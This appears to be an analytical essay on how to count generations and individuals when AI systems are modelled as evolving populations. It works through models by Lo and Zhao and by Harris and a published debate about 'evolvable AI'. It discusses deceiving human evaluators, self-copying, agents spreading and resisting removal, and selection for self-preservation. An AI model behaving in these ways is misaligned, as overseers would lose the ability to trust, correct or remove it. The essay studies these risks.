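Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when natural selection would favour AI systems that help people. They treat each "AI instance" as an individual and define it as the computing power needed to run one copy of a reference model, so one copy of a larger model counts as several instances. If a company replaced ten running copies of the reference model with ten copies of a model that needed five times the computing power, the population would grow from 10 to 50.

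In one published model, a generation is one cycle of training and deployment, assumed to last between three months and a year. With human generations of 25 to 30 years, that gives 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation.

In this model, an instance becomes a parent by earning revenue and attention that support more instances, and its offspring are the instances carried into the next cycle. Individuals live for exactly one generation, so an instance that keeps running from one cycle to the next counts as an offspring of its earlier self. An instance that people restore after a failure also counts as an offspring, although restarting a single agent from a backup is better described as a repair. This definition suits Lo and Zhao's purpose, which is to track how much computing power each lineage controls.

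In the model, an instance either spends everything it earns on replication or gives up a share, c, of its earnings to provide a service to people. In each generation, a shared fault stops a whole lineage with probability p, and people then prefer to restore the instances that helped them. If people always recognise the helpful instances, give no other rewards, and are the only ones who can restore a lineage, selection favours a lineage in which a fraction p/c of the instances help. For example, if p is 10% and c is 20%, half of the instances help.

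Lo and Zhao note that this result depends on how one defines a generation. Suppose those figures describe a one-year cycle, and someone switches to six-month cycles. The chance of a failure per cycle drops to about 5%. If the service still takes 20% of each cycle's earnings, the favoured share drops to about a quarter. If the service takes 10% instead, the favoured share stays near half. Anyone who changes the cycle length therefore has to measure both the chance of failure and the percentage of earnings the service takes again.

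The number of AI generations in a human generation matters even more for some results. For example, if people help all instances equally, failures are rare, and helping people reduces an instance's copying by 5%, a lineage that always helps shrinks by about 5% per AI generation relative to one that never helps.

| AI generations per human generation | Relative size of the helpful lineage after one human generation |
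| --- | --- |
| 25 | 28% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 120 | 0.2% |

The two ends of Lo and Zhao's own range differ by a factor of about 130.

The models' predictions also depend on what counts as an individual. If instances act independently, some can help while others don't, which protects the lineage against failures with less sacrifice. If they all act together, either all of them help in a given generation or none do. Suppose p is 5%, c is 10%, and a lineage can restore itself a fifth as well as people can. Selection then favours helping in 31% of instances if they act independently, but never if they act together. If the lineage can restore itself only a tenth as well as people can, selection favours helping in about 40% of instances if they act independently, and always if they act together.

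### A generation as one step of design

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors. In the model, each individual is a program, and its parent is the program that designed it. People control each program's fitness, which is the computing power they give to its descendants, but not what it designs.

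The possible programs form a branching tree, and each step along a branch is one generation. In symbols,

y(t + 1) = QF y(t).

Here y is the amount of each program, F multiplies each amount by the program's fitness, and Q divides the result among the programs it designs. Suppose the population starts as one unit of a program that has a fitness of 2 and designs program A three-quarters of the time and program B a quarter of the time. The next generation has 1.5 units of A and 0.5 units of B. If A's fitness is 1 and B's is 4, the generation after that has 1.5 units descended from A and 2 units descended from B. B's line has grown from 25% of the population to 57%.

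B's line could still die out later if B designs poor successors. Harris therefore judges a program by its "lineage exponent", the factor by which its descendants multiply per generation in the long run. In the model, all programs take each step together and have the same time limit for designing a successor. If one lineage copied itself twice as often as another, the model would have to represent it as having higher fitness.

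Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. Harris gives the example of a chain in which each program designs one successor less fit than itself. Each successor counts as a new generation, even though the same chain could describe one agent that keeps rewriting itself and has no competitors.

Harris's main result also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and goes on to produce only more copies. Harris calls the second assumption η-locking. Under these assumptions, average fitness approaches the highest value that reachable programs attain or approach, because locked lines preserve good designs when they appear and the fittest of these lines eventually outgrow everything else.

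The theorem works only if exact copies count as descendants. Under η-locking with limited fitness, locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population, and no births among them would count if offspring had to differ from their parents.

A weaker assumption is that every program has at least a chance η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, but nothing locks. Average fitness can then rise and fall forever, and the only guarantee is that the population's long-run growth factor is at least η times the maximum fitness. If η is 10% and the maximum fitness is 2, this floor is 0.2, so the population could still shrink by 80% per generation.

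| | Lo and Zhao's coevolution model | Harris's self-design model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual | A fixed amount of computing power | A program |
| Parent | The instance whose earnings paid for the new one | The program that designed the new one |
| Generation | One cycle of training and deployment | One step of design |
| An agent that keeps running unchanged | An offspring of its earlier self | A copy one step further along the tree |
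| An individual with two parents | Not possible | Not possible |

The same AI system can have different parents under the two models. Suppose a company uses its chatbot's earnings to pay for a new system, a coding agent designs that system, and its starting weights come from a third system. The chatbot is the parent in Lo and Zhao's sense, and the coding agent is the parent in Harris's. Tracing copied weights would make the third system the parent.

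### One month, four counts

An invented lineage shows how much the choice of event can matter. Over a month, an agent copies itself, its copy does the same, and so on for four copyings in a row. The agents make 40 edits to their memory files and rewrite their own scaffold in place twice. The owner also fine-tunes the third copy before it produces the fourth. Meanwhile, the success rate on a fixed set of tasks rises from 40% to 60%.

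| Event counted as a generation | Generations | Average length | Gain per generation | Question it fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | 4 | 7.5 days | 5 points | How much do offspring differ from their parents? |
| Memory edit | 40 | 18 hours | 0.5 points | How fast do new variants arise in the text? |
| In-place scaffold rewrite | 2 | 15 days | 10 points | How much changes between versions of the program? |
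| Fine-tuning run | 1 | 30 days | 20 points | How much changes between versions of the weights? |

The fastest of the four rates is 40 times the slowest, although all four describe the same agents over the same month. Lo and Zhao's unit would give yet another rate, because their cycle lasts three to 12 months. Scaling the month's gain up to a full cycle would give 60 to 240 points per generation, but a score that starts at 40% can rise by at most 60 points.

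None of these rates shows which events caused the improvement. Suppose the owner tests the agents after every event and finds that the edits added 12 points in total, the fine-tuning added 10, and the rewrites lost 2. Copying added nothing, even though the gain per copying is 5 points. That figure is still useful as a measure of how much change builds up between one birth and the next. To find the average gain from an edit, the owner would divide the 12 points by the 40 edits, which gives 0.3 points rather than 0.5.

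The choice of rule can also change which of two lineages appears to improve faster. A second lineage might gain the same 20 points in the same month, with eight copyings and ten edits. It would improve half as fast as the first lineage per copying (2.5 points against 5) but four times as fast per edit (2 points against 0.5). A paper that reported only "the rate per generation" could support either conclusion.

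### Is there a population to count yet?

Some researchers doubt that AI systems form an evolving population. The dispute began with *Evolvable AI*, a paper that the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published in *PNAS* in April 2026. According to its abstract, which The Living Library reprints, AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution "may soon emerge". The paper distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and people lose control. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), a commentary on the paper, argues that today's models already meet the conditions for evolution because people copy them, they vary, and developers reuse some variants more than others.

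The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that July with *Domesticated, not feral*, a letter to the journal. A feral animal descends from domestic animals but lives and breeds without human control. Boudry and Simon Friederich had already drawn this distinction in *The Selfish Machine*, where they accepted that AI systems reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. The letter condenses his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which argues that people have controlled AI's reproduction throughout its history.

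The Darwin Gödel Machine is one of their test cases, and they disagree about who does the selecting. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem, because it explores new agents in an open-ended way and improves its own ability to write code. Boudry objects that people chose the coding tests, and that success on those tests largely determines which agents have offspring. But Boudry accepts that breeding and blind evolution both satisfy Lewontin's conditions. Both sides could count the machine's generations in the same way, since its archive records every agent's parent.

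Müller and colleagues disagree more sharply with Boudry about freely downloadable models. They argue that when many hobbyists, companies and competitors copy and alter a model, the result looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. Boudry answers that it is still breeding when many people do it. Thousands of people produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds, often without any plan, and their different tastes led the animals to develop in many directions. Boudry's history is right, but it doesn't show that anyone controlled the overall result.

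Boudry's case for calm also relies on a number of generations. He writes that a drive for self-preservation would have to come from programming or from "thousands of generations of blind selection". How long that would take depends on what counts as a generation. A thousand of Lo and Zhao's cycles would last between 250 and 1,000 years. A thousand copyings would take about 21 years at the invented lineage's rate of four a month, and less than three years at one a day. In his later essay *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry writes of millions of rounds, and a million daily copyings would take about 2,700 years.

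A number borrowed from biology may not apply to AI systems. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, points out that AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. A single generation could then contain far more change than one generation of bacteria.

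A more basic objection is that there may be no lasting individuals to count. Boudry quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who observes that one AI "system" may consist of dozens of models that start up for a short task and never form a persistent whole. Such a system leaves no offspring, and its models usually come from files that a developer maintains. This description seems fair for many commercial services, but it fits poorly with an agent that keeps its own memory and identity files for months and then passes them on.

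In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. They concede that this ability is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but argue that it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. The origin of the ability doesn't matter for counting generations. If a model learned to copy files because its developers trained it to be good with computers, its first working copy would still begin a new generation. Whether selection then shapes the lineage depends on what happens to the copies.

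### Does it matter that people do the copying?

Much of the dispute conflates making the copies with choosing which agents to copy, though people can do either one without the other.

| | People choose which agents have offspring | Nobody sets a standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People make the copies | An owner copies the files of the agent that works best | People pass on a persona's text because it appeals to them |
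| Agents make the copies | Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine write their own successors, and tests that people designed decide which become parents | Agents spread to any machine they can reach, and those that are hardest to remove last longest |

A generation can pass in all four cases, just as it does when a grower raises an apple tree from a cutting.

The persona in the top right is the hardest case to classify as breeding or blind selection. Boudry would probably call it breeding, since he rejects the idea that poodles "manipulate" people by being cute. But the people who share the text needn't intend to produce any particular kind of AI, and the persona's own words encourage them to share it.

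Lo and Zhao use a model of human control to show that who does the selecting has a large effect on which traits spread. Suppose helping people reduces an instance's offspring by 10%, and people cut the offspring of unhelpful instances by 30%. If people never misjudge an instance and there are no failures, helpful instances have 0.9 offspring for every 0.7 that unhelpful ones have. After ten generations, the ratio of helpful to unhelpful instances has risen about twelvefold. If people then stop interfering, unhelpful instances have 1 offspring for every 0.9 that helpful ones have, so selection reverses and ten more generations cut the ratio to 35% of its peak.

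Human choice also doesn't guarantee that people get the trait they want. Müller and colleagues argue that breeders of complex AI systems will have to judge them by their behaviour, which could hide rare but catastrophic faults. Boudry replies that dog breeders also worked from appearance and behaviour for thousands of years. The comparison is weaker if an AI system can influence the people judging it. Harris proves that, under η-locking and limited fitness, a population evolves towards the maximum of both real ability and deception of human evaluators if deception adds to a program's fitness independently of ability.

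Boudry's two essays are hard to reconcile on how deception affects a model's fitness. In the earlier one, deception lowers fitness because developers retrain models that seem deceptive and select against the trait in later releases. In the later one, a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend at all on how well it deceives anyone. But if developers reject the models they catch deceiving, a model whose deception goes unnoticed has a better chance of contributing to the next release.

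In a second letter to the journal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) try to turn the argument into a test that an inspector could apply. They propose asking of any AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would check for five things: the ability to create new instances, lasting changes that those instances can inherit, sources of variation, selection among variants, and access to the outside world. One of their examples is Continual Harness, a method that lets an agent revise its prompt, skills and memory during a single unbroken run. Such an agent could make hundreds of heritable changes without producing any offspring.

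Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records that cover prompts, memory, tools, adapters and merged models. Counting births would also require each new agent's record to name the agent whose files it started from and give the time of copying. A list of successive versions alone would look the same for one agent that had changed forty times and for a chain of forty agents.
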